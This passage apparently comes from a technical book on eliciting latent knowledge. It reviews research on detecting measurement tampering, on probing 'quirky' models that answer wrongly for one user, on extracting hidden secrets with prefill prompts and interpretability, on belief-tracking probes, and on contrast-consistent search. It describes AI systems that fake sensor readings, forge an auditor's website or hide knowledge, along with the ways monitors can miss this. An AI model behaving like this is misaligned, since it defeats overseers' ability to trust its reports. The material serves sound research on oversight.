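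In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains one diamond. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the printed contents. A diamond has a shine and hardness of 5 and prints as "Diamond". A small language model reads the code and learns to predict the measurements, just as the SmartVault predictor learns to predict footage.

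In both of these programs, the robber takes the last item in the list:

| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the protector does | Adds shiny glass after the diamond | Puts a hard rock before the diamond, makes the shine check always return 5, and makes the vault always print "Diamond" |
| What the robber takes | The glass | The diamond |
| What is left | The diamond | The rock |
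| Shine | 5 | 5 |
| Hardness | 5 | 5 |
| Printed contents | Include "Diamond" | Include "Diamond" |

An overseer who sees only the measurements would conclude that the diamond is safe both times.

Roger and colleagues wrote templates for the protector's and robber's actions. The 29 easy templates never produce false measurements, but the 76 hard ones can. Trusted programs use only the easy templates and represent situations that people fully understand. Untrusted programs use both kinds.

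| Training cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond there | 2,500 |
| Trusted, diamond gone | 2,500 |
| Untrusted, real positive | 8,000 |
| Untrusted, fake positive | 2,000 |
| Untrusted, all measurements negative | 7,000 |
| Untrusted, measurements disagree | 3,000 |

The training data includes the measurements for all 25,000 programs and identifies which ones are trusted, but not which of the 10,000 untrusted positives are fake.

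A reporter that just repeated the measurements would be right about every trusted program and about 90% of the untrusted ones. Roger and colleagues therefore evaluate reporters only on the positives, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. If three real positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fakes score 0.6 and 0.2, the real one scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A reporter that repeats the measurements gives every positive the same score. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

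### Detecting tampering without labelled examples

One technique is to freeze the network that predicts the measurements and train a linear probe on the trusted cases. Its weakness is that the labels of those cases fit "all the measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" equally well. Four other techniques use both the trusted and untrusted cases.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish the 3,000 cases with conflicting measurements from the trusted cases. If somebody hacks two sensors and forgets the third, the measurements conflict. If the network represents failed and successful tampering in similar ways, the probe should also detect successful tampering.

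*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. The untrusted positives include both real and fake ones, but the fakes may look less like the trusted cases and so get more extreme scores.

*Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction that separates untrusted positives from untrusted negatives, then trains a probe on the trusted cases. The two-direction example from the discussion of labels shows why this could work. There the activations were

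a = s·u + h·v

with u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 3). An ordinary probe wrongly reported that the diamond was in place when a person was fooled. Let h now be +1 if all the measurements are positive and −1 otherwise. The diamond is there in 80% of the untrusted positives, so s averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the average activations are (1.2, 3). For the negatives they are (−2, −3). The direction to remove is the difference, (3.2, 6), and the only direction left is perpendicular to it, such as (6, −3.2). Along that direction the scores are:

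| | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, measurements positive | (2, 3) | 2.4 |
| Diamond gone, measurements negative | (−2, −3) | −2.4 |
| Diamond gone, measurements positive | (−2, 3) | −21.6 |

The probe learns from the trusted cases that a positive score means "there", and it then classifies the fake correctly. The technique depends on the fakes, though. Without any, the direction to remove would be (4, 6) and both kinds of trusted case would score zero, so the probe would have nothing to learn from. This fits a result from Roger and colleagues, who varied the mixture and found that erasure beat the other techniques only when fakes made up a large share of the positives.

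*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole network instead of adding a probe. The network still predicts each measurement in every case, but it is no longer trained to predict "all positive" on the untrusted positives. Ideally, its "all positive" prediction will then depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

### Results on four datasets

Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, and the measurements are what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In some of the stories, the AI forges the website. In another, a piece of text gets three edits if it meets a certain condition, but other conditions can trigger similar edits, and the question is whether the text meets the original condition. In the last, the question is whether a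 program is correct, and the measurements are test cases. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

| Technique | Diamonds | Stories | Edited text | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best, but far from perfect | Better than baselines | No gain |
| Dirtiness | 0.91 | Better than baselines | Better than baselines | No gain |
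| Concept erasure | Better than baselines | Better than baselines | No clear gain | No gain |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No clear gain | No gain |
| Probe trained on true labels | Highest | Nearly perfect | Highest | Highest |

The last row is a ceiling that shows how much a probe can read from the network when someone supplies the true answers, including for the fakes. The paper is inconsistent about how close the four techniques come to this ceiling on the diamonds. All four fall well short in the detailed results, but according to the summary they come close to matching it.

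The simple plan did worst on the stories. The true-label probe was nearly perfect, so the network held the information in a form that a linear probe could read. Yet probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes above the real positives. People had made no labelling errors in this experiment. The probes learned some feature that predicted success in the simple, trusted stories but tended to predict the opposite in the others.

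The good results on diamonds may partly reflect how Roger and colleagues generated the programs. When they replaced the Python keywords and common words with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before. The researchers take this as a hint that the model mostly finds patterns in the data that have little to do with its knowledge of Python. The detectors also worked on action templates absent from training, so they hadn't just memorised particular tricks.

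The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a probe can score well by detecting either tampering or the diamond. For the diamond test set, Roger and colleagues left out real positives in which some measurement would have stayed positive even without the diamond. This excludes many cases where somebody tampered but the diamond was safe. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop rewarding an AI for tampering, but an overseer who asked where the diamond was would want to know which of the two the probe detects.

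### From a good score to a usable alarm

Even with an AUROC of 0.93, an overseer who chooses a cut-off that catches most of the fake positives may also reject many real ones. If the scores of real and fake positives formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives. With the numbers in the diamond training set, the overseer would catch 1,900 fakes and reject about 2,600 real positives.

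It is possible in principle to choose the cut-off without true labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled diamond scores and set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes. Their two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Roger and colleagues expect this method to be harder to use with real data, where each group may form several clusters.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows how badly this can go with detectors that use a model's activations to spot jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). On Llama 2, the detection rate for one family of jailbreaks rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Mistral, detection of the same family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples the researchers happened to draw, although the overall AUROC barely changed.

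A high AUROC can also result from how the test was built. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, applies three checks to every AUROC above 0.85. It resamples the test cases to see how stable the score is, shuffles the labels to see whether the score falls to about 0.5, and compares the detector with a classifier that uses only the text. If the detector's and classifier's scores differ by less than 0.05, the detector may have picked up only surface features of the text. The comparison with the text classifier matters most for a planted gap, because experimenters who write the deceptive cases may give them a recognisable style.

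### Models that are wrong for Bob

In the diamond experiments, nobody taught the network where the diamond was, so a probe might fail because the network hadn't learned this. Mallen and colleagues removed much of this doubt by training models to give both the right answer and a particular wrong one. They built 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each. This produced 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob.

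In the addition dataset, Bob's error is to add one to the first digit of the sum:

| Statement | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 31 + 46 = 77 | True | False |
| 31 + 46 = 87 | False | True |

A probe trained only on prompts with Alice could learn to detect either whether the statement is correct or whether the model is about to answer "True". These can differ when Bob appears, because the model may then answer "True" to a false statement or "False" to a correct one.

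In the main test, Mallen and colleagues also varied difficulty, training each probe on the easiest 25% of Alice's questions and testing it on the hardest 25% of Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. This setup imitates an overseer who can label only easy questions, on which the model is honest, and must rely on the probe for hard questions, on which the model may be dishonest.

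The layer matters a great deal. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer l at which the probe does nearly as well as it ever does on its own kind of training question:

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule uses only Alice's easy questions, so a real overseer could apply it.

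To measure success, they compare the probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and scored against the truth. The ceiling is a probe trained on true answers in Alice's prompts. The share of the gap recovered is

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method ran the model twice on each question, once with "True" added at the end and once with "False", and fitted a logistic regression to both sets of activations together. On Bob's hard questions it had an average AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. From these rounded figures,

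(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

and Mallen and colleagues report 75% from the unrounded ones. Without the restriction to easy training questions, the method recovered 89%. Moving from easy questions to hard ones therefore cost something, but the probe still did far better than the model's own answers.

Results varied widely around the average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on which hemisphere a city is in, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On state and provincial capitals the figure was −103%. Bob's mistake there is to name the largest city, which is often the capital, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. With a gap that small, a probe that scored about 0.85, just 0.04 below the floor, would come out at about −100%. The measure is of little use when the mistaken answers are nearly the same as the true ones.

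A probe trained on true answers in Bob's own prompts reached 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's. So the activations still contained the right answer when the models gave the wrong one, and most of the missing performance came from the difficulty of finding that answer with a probe trained on easy, honest examples. The share recovered also rose with the capability of the original model, which is encouraging for using such probes on much larger models.

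Instead of asking for the right answer, an overseer might ask only whether to trust the model on this occasion. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list of numbers, x, for each question. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list, μ, and the matrix Σ of how the numbers vary together. They then measured how unusual a new question was by

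√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For the best methods, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector seems to respond to at least some of the change in behaviour, and not only to the name Bob, because it did clearly worse on datasets where Bob's answers differ little from Alice's, such as capitals and science.

### Secrets that a model will not tell

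Both experiments so far test the probe on a yes-or-no question, but an overseer may not know what to ask. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo, each with its own secret word. A model gives hints about its word but never says it, even if the player guesses right. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

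Two of the methods use the model's internal activations. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the activations at a middle layer, to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some of these features correspond to particular words. Cywiński and colleagues applied both methods at layer 32 while the model gave hints, and took the words or features with the highest averages.

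| Method | Word found in at least 1 of 10 attempts | Correct over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Begin the model's reply for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Begin the model's reply for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
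| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The methods that read activations easily beat direct questions. But in the top-five rows, the overseer gets up to 50 candidates over ten attempts, so comparing those rows with a single guess per attempt is unfair. The most successful method reads only the hints. Cywiński and colleagues play down this result, which is reasonable because a model with a hidden objective would not give helpful clues about it.

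Several of the same researchers extended the test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Besides Taboo models, they trained models that act as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that follows encoded instructions without revealing what they are. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret, with or without evidence from one of the methods.

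On ordinary prompts, words and features from the activations made the smaller model's guesses significantly better in most settings. The same evidence from the original model, before it learned the secret, mostly made no difference or made the guesses worse. On direct requests for the secret, the most effective methods needed no access to activations. Writing the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or getting the model to write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and encoded-instruction models. Reading the activations helped less, and almost nothing worked on the Taboo models.

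Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a question without recalling the secret. A probe can't find the secret in activations that don't contain it. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that models seemed to work out the contents of boxes only when the text called for them. An overseer should therefore probe while the model is using the information, which may not be when somebody asks about it.

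In an earlier draft of their paper, they trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on material about the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret in general and made methods that read activations look unrealistically good on Taboo. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The same problem may have inflated the figures in the first Taboo study.

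### What carries over to a real overseer

A quirky model can give Bob wrong answers without representing an overseer. It can compute the right answer, then switch to the wrong one near the end because the prompt contains Bob's name. This would explain why middle layers followed the truth and later ones followed the output. In that case, a probe on an early enough layer has no strong alternative to the truth to pick up. In the SmartVault, though, the predictor may represent how things look before it represents how they are, so choosing an early layer might make matters worse.

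The diamond programs are closer to the real problem in this respect. The network has to represent what the measurements will show, so the probe could learn to read that instead of what is true. This may be why training on trusted cases did so much worse on Roger and colleagues' stories than on Mallen and colleagues' questions. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, and nobody has isolated the cause.

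The quirky models also knew the correct answers before they were trained to give wrong ones. Most of them acquired the quirk through LoRA, a method that adds a small adjustment to a network's weights and may leave the earlier knowledge where it was. Mallen and colleagues checked this by retraining all the weights instead. On the models they compared, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76% with LoRA, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA. But the fully retrained models also started from a network that already knew the answers. A model that developed its knowledge and its reasons to hide it at the same time might store that knowledge quite differently.

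None of these models was under pressure to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, and their best technique learns from botched attempts at tampering. They warn that an AI rewarded for good-looking measurements would produce few of these. They suggest supplying the missing examples by having people stage partial tampering, or by training a copy of the AI to tamper carelessly in a safe environment.

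All this limits what a success can show. A failure is more informative, provided that a probe trained on true labels succeeds on the same activations. The program dataset doesn't clearly meet that condition, because even with true labels the models predicted correctness poorly, and they may have predicted the test results without ever working out whether the function was right. The story dataset does meet it. The activations contained the information, the trusted labels were correct, and nothing was trying to evade the probe, yet the probe still scored the fakes higher. If a method fails under those conditions, we need a specific reason to expect it to do better on a real vault. Greater model size might be one, since the quirky results improved with capability. Planted tests are easy enough to run that researchers can check that reason before anyone relies on it.

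## Separating the model's view from views it attributes to others

Researchers can test whether a network represents a person's belief separately from the truth by using stories about mistaken characters, because these stories specify both what happened and what each character could see.

### Noor and the swapped milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took their stories from BigToM, a test set that GPT-4 generated from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher:

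| Noor | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Misses the swap | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| Misses the swap | Oat milk | No | Yes |

They ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true (the view of an all-knowing reader, which they call the "oracle") and another to predict whether the protagonist believed it. The oracle probes were accurate for many heads, especially in the middle layers. Most of the protagonist probes did no better than guessing, but those for a small group of middle-layer heads exceeded 80% accuracy.

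The second result is the more telling one. Let o be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let v be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. Whether she believes the statement is then

p = o × v

Like the colour of an Othello disc, p is the product of two facts, and a linear probe cannot multiply. If the probe can read p from an attention head, Mistral has very probably combined the two facts itself. The oracle's view is easier to get from a shallow cue, such as whether the statement names the last milk mentioned in the story.

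In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 12 versions of Llama 2 and Pythia. Probes for the oracle's view approached 100% accuracy, and reached 95% even on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, which makes it more plausible that these probes relied on a shallow cue. Probes for the protagonist's view reached about 80% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 60% on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Their accuracy rose with model size, and by up to 29 percentage points with further training to follow instructions.

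The protagonist probes also lost accuracy when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant second statement, while the oracle probes' accuracy barely changed. In a later version of the work, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used control tasks and concluded that the representations of others' beliefs are brittle but not just by-products of spurious correlations.

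### Pushing the model towards Noor's view

To see whether Mistral uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues selected the most informative heads and pushed their outputs in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what the protagonist believes. The table gives the share of correct answers when the protagonist is right about the facts (true belief) and when she is mistaken (false belief). The last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

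| Model and edit | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, towards "she believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, away from "it is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, towards "she believes it and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
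| DeepSeek-7B, towards "she believes it and it is false" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The most effective edit doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, from 0.33 to 0.66, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs by ten points. Some loss is expected because the edit pushes the model towards treating the protagonist as mistaken even when she is not, though Zhu and colleagues attribute part of it to answers in an invalid format. On DeepSeek, the share of stories with both answers correct hardly changed, so the edit mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

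Mistral can represent the truth separately from a person's mistaken belief, which helps ELK because a direct reporter has a representation of the truth to read. But a linear probe can decode the mistaken belief too, so even a probe this simple could become a human simulator. Far more of Mistral's attention heads encode the truth than the mistaken belief, which should favour the direct reporter. That advantage may shrink in the models that matter most, because the protagonist's belief becomes easier to decode as models grow and receive more training, while the oracle's view can already be decoded almost perfectly.

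### Where the two views are stored

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how larger models answer such questions. Most of the detail comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

Suppose the first drink in a story is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at the last token with those from another story, in which tea came first and was the right answer. When they did this at a layer between 34 and 52, Llama answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. After layer 56, it answered "tea". This suggests that the last token carries a pointer to "the drink mentioned first" up to about layer 52, and the model retrieves the drink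 itself afterwards. The researchers call this a lookback. If the text says that one character can watch the other, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve what the other character did.

A probe for "beer" at the last token would therefore find little before layer 52, even though the model already contains the information needed to find the answer. Tang and colleagues found something similar with boxes.

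Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a person's belief separate from the facts. They gave models with 7 or 14 billion parameters texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They searched for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer, and tested each set by copying the activations along those directions from one text to another.

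The two views share the directions that store the colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect, depending on the model. A second set of directions, at the last token of the question, separates the two views. Steele and colleagues call this set a router. When they copied the router's contents from a text about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and never to the colour in the other text. Belief and reality have different routers, and using the wrong one had at most 28% of the effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B during normal processing cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

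A probe that finds "red" in the shared directions does not show whose view that is. The model may still encode this elsewhere. In one of the models, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished perfectly between colours from the sentence about belief and colours from the sentence about reality. A researcher who tested only edits to the shared directions would miss this and wrongly conclude that the model does not separate the two views.

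### Cues in the wording

A model might also answer false-belief questions from patterns of words, without working out what anyone believes. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 passages in which one character moves another's belongings from a start location to an end location. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers computed

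log P(start) − log P(end)

which should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether he had seen it. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Trott and colleagues then used each model's scores to predict the answers of 613 people. For every model, the prediction improved when they added whether John saw the move, so the word statistics these models had learned do not fully explain how people attribute beliefs. Those statistics may explain a smaller effect, in which both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". The size of this effect in people fell within the range for models.

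These results measure behaviour, and most of the models were small by current standards. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 already answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly. The lookback and router experiments are better evidence that some models do more than match phrases, because they intervene on the steps between input and output. Still, the effect of "thinks" suggests that a belief probe trained on a single wording might partly detect the verb. Steele and colleagues checked for this in one model and found that a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

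A model can also fail because it did not track the events in the story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which found that false-belief accuracy rises with size among the OLMo-2 models, controls for this by asking about the character who moved the object and must know where it is. If a model gets this wrong, it has not tracked the events, so its errors about the other character are weak evidence about how it handles beliefs.

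### Is the all-knowing reader the model?

Zhu and colleagues say the oracle probe reads the model's "own belief status", and *Agentic Large Language Models* also equates the omniscient reader with the model. But the narrator of a BigToM story is always right, so "true" and "asserted by the narrator" have the same labels, and the probe may have learned either. The experiments with Anna's cup have the same limitation, because the text states the cup's real colour.

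A text with an unreliable narrator would separate the model's view from the narrator's. Suppose a guard writes in a report that the diamond was safe all night, but also that the scale under the pedestal read zero from two o'clock. A careful reader would conclude that the diamond was gone. If the model could predict from this report that the morning shift would find an empty pedestal, but the oracle probe still classified "The diamond was safe all night" as true, the probe would be reading the guard's view.

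Some people doubt that a model trained only to predict text has a view of its own. Such a model learns to continue an astrology column as an astrologer would and a physics textbook as a physicist would. On this account, the model only simulates a large range of writers, so every probe finds a simulated writer's opinion and there is no secret knowledge to elicit. At most, the middle layers might hold a pooled representation of the facts, which later layers adjust to suit the writer.

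One reply is that predicting text often requires facts that the people in it don't believe. Even if neither Noor nor her customer knows about the swap, the customer may remark that the coffee tastes of almonds. A model that tracked only their beliefs would not predict this remark. Representing the pitcher once, along with what each person missed, is also simpler than keeping a complete picture of the café for each person.

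The doubter can fairly answer that the almond milk is a fact only in the story as its author imagined it. But a lot of text outside fiction records things that no author chose, such as laboratory measurements and match results. A model can predict these better by inferring what caused them, even if none of the writers had worked out the causes. The objection also barely applies to the SmartVault predictor, which learns from camera footage and has no writers to imitate.

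After pretraining, developers train chat models to answer as one fairly stable assistant, and they train agents on tasks where success depends on what really happens, which rewards an accurate picture of the situation. This training doesn't guarantee that a model has a single view, because an unusual prompt may bring out a different persona. A researcher should therefore check that a probe gives the same answer about the same facts whichever persona is active.

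*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) takes a more practical approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People predict what animals will do by working out what the animals believe, and ascribing beliefs to a language model may be justified if it similarly leads to better theories of what the model does. The paper measures, among other properties, whether changing one belief also changes the others that follow from it.

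This suggests two edits that would give "the model's own view" a testable meaning. If a researcher changes the representation of what is in the pitcher, the predicted taste of the coffee should change but Noor's description of it should not. Changing the representation of Noor's belief should do the reverse. A direct reporter needs to read a representation that passes the first half of this test, whether or not it should be called a "belief", a philosophical question that Steele and colleagues also leave open.

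### Scoring the four cells

The design of the Noor experiment can serve as a general test of a reporter. An evaluator would vary what is true and what the overseer believes independently, then score the probe only on the two combinations where the overseer is wrong.

In Noor's stories the four cells are equally common, so a probe that read only her belief would be right about the facts half the time and would be easy to detect. Real monitoring data is much less balanced. Suppose an overseer is right about the diamond in 950 of 1,000 cases. The next table compares a perfect human simulator with an imperfect direct reporter that is right 90% of the time in every cell.

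| Diamond | Overseer thinks | Cases | Human simulator right | Direct reporter right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | There | 700 | 700 | 630 |
| Gone | Gone | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Gone | There | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| There | Gone | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

A researcher who chose by overall accuracy would pick the human simulator, which is wrong in all 50 cases where the overseer needs help. The direct reporter is right in 45 of them.

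The two disagreement cells also need separate scores. A probe that detects tampering and always classifies it as theft would be right about the 40 missing diamonds. It would be wrong about the other ten, where the diamond is still there but the camera shows it missing, perhaps because someone fixed a picture of an empty pedestal in front of the lens. Pooling the cells gives an accuracy of 80%, which looks respectable, while averaging their separate scores of 100% and 0% gives 50%.

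Ten cases are too few for a reliable score. If a probe's true accuracy in a cell is p, the 95% margin of error for n independent cases is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the 95% margin of error is 19 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 140 cases in each cell, so experimenters should create extra disagreement cases instead of relying on a random sample to include enough of them.

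A low score could also mean that the trick fooled the model as well as the overseer. One check is to train a probe on true labels from the disagreement cells, like the one Roger and colleagues used as a ceiling. Another is to ask the model for a prediction that depends on the diamond, such as what the camera will show after the fake screen rips, and to score the original probe separately on the cases the model predicts correctly.

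### From a character to an overseer

Noor and Anna are characters in the text, which says what they saw or think, but an overseer may not appear in the input. The model would have to infer what the overseer believes from, for example, which doors the camera covers, and might never make that inference unless it helped with its task. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models may apply what they know about other minds only when the context looks like a test of it. So a probe could pass the four-cell test on stories about Noor and behave differently in a vault.

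Directions for stated beliefs seem to work fairly well for inferred ones too. Besides texts that state what Anna believes, Steele and colleagues used texts in which a character's belief depends on whom she saw painting the cup. In the models without instruction training, the directions for either kind of belief had 74% to 97% of the effect on the other kind. In an instruction-trained version of Qwen, however, the directions for stated beliefs had only 47% of the effect on inferred ones.

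If a network represented an overseer's belief along the same directions as characters' beliefs, researchers could use stories to find those directions and remove them before training a probe on the vault. In the earlier two-direction example, with u = (2, 0) for the truth and v = (0, 3) for the person's conclusion, removing v leaves (2, 0) for the trusted "in place" cases and (−2, 0) for the trusted "gone" cases, so difference-in-means gives the weights (4, 0). When the diamond is gone and the person is fooled, the score is 4 × (−2) = −8, and the probe correctly reports a theft. Unlike the erasure technique that Roger and colleagues tested, this would not require any fakes among the vault data. But if the network represents the overseer's belief along some other direction, removing the direction for Noor's belief will leave the overseer's intact.

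To find out, experimenters could put the overseer in the input and vary what the camera covers independently of where the diamond is, while the model works on some other task. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a related experiment, in which researchers would edit a model's representations of other players' beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on working out what others know. Nobody in the game asks about beliefs, so the edit would show whether the model uses these representations when it acts. The book reports no known example of such an experiment.

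## Training a probe without labels

A probe trained on people's labels may learn to repeat people's mistakes, so some researchers have tried to train probes without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, rely instead on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features inside a language model to follow this pattern.

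### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher writes two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove its effect, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts.

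A linear probe then gives each text a score z and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

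Suppose a thief has put a picture in front of the lens and taken the diamond, and it is raining. The two texts say that the diamond is in the vault and that it is not. If a probe's scores are always 3 or −3, its probabilities are 0.95 or 0.05:

| What the probe reads | p("in the vault") | p("not in the vault") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text is true | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
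| Whether it is raining | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rain probe does badly because the weather is the same in both texts. However, a probe that reads whether the text is false would also have a loss of 0.0025, so the loss does not determine which answer means "true". Burns and colleagues report whichever reading is more accurate, which requires labels, although they describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, in principle, using statements joined by "and".

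CCS was tested on six language models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, which were meant to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the probe stayed accurate even as the model's answers got worse.

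### Any feature that flips will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, h(q), with values 0 and 1, and let

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever h is. A second theorem covers probabilities between 0 and 1. Given any probe and any other set of answers, replacing p with 1 − p on every question where the two disagree produces a new probe that gives the other answers and has the same loss (in a slightly corrected version of the formula).

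These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, the inputs were film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

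This may seem odd, since the added word is the same in both texts, like the rain. But subtracting the averages can turn it into a feature that flips. Suppose one activation has these values:

| Text ends with | Before: "positive" | Before: "negative" | After: "positive" | After: "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
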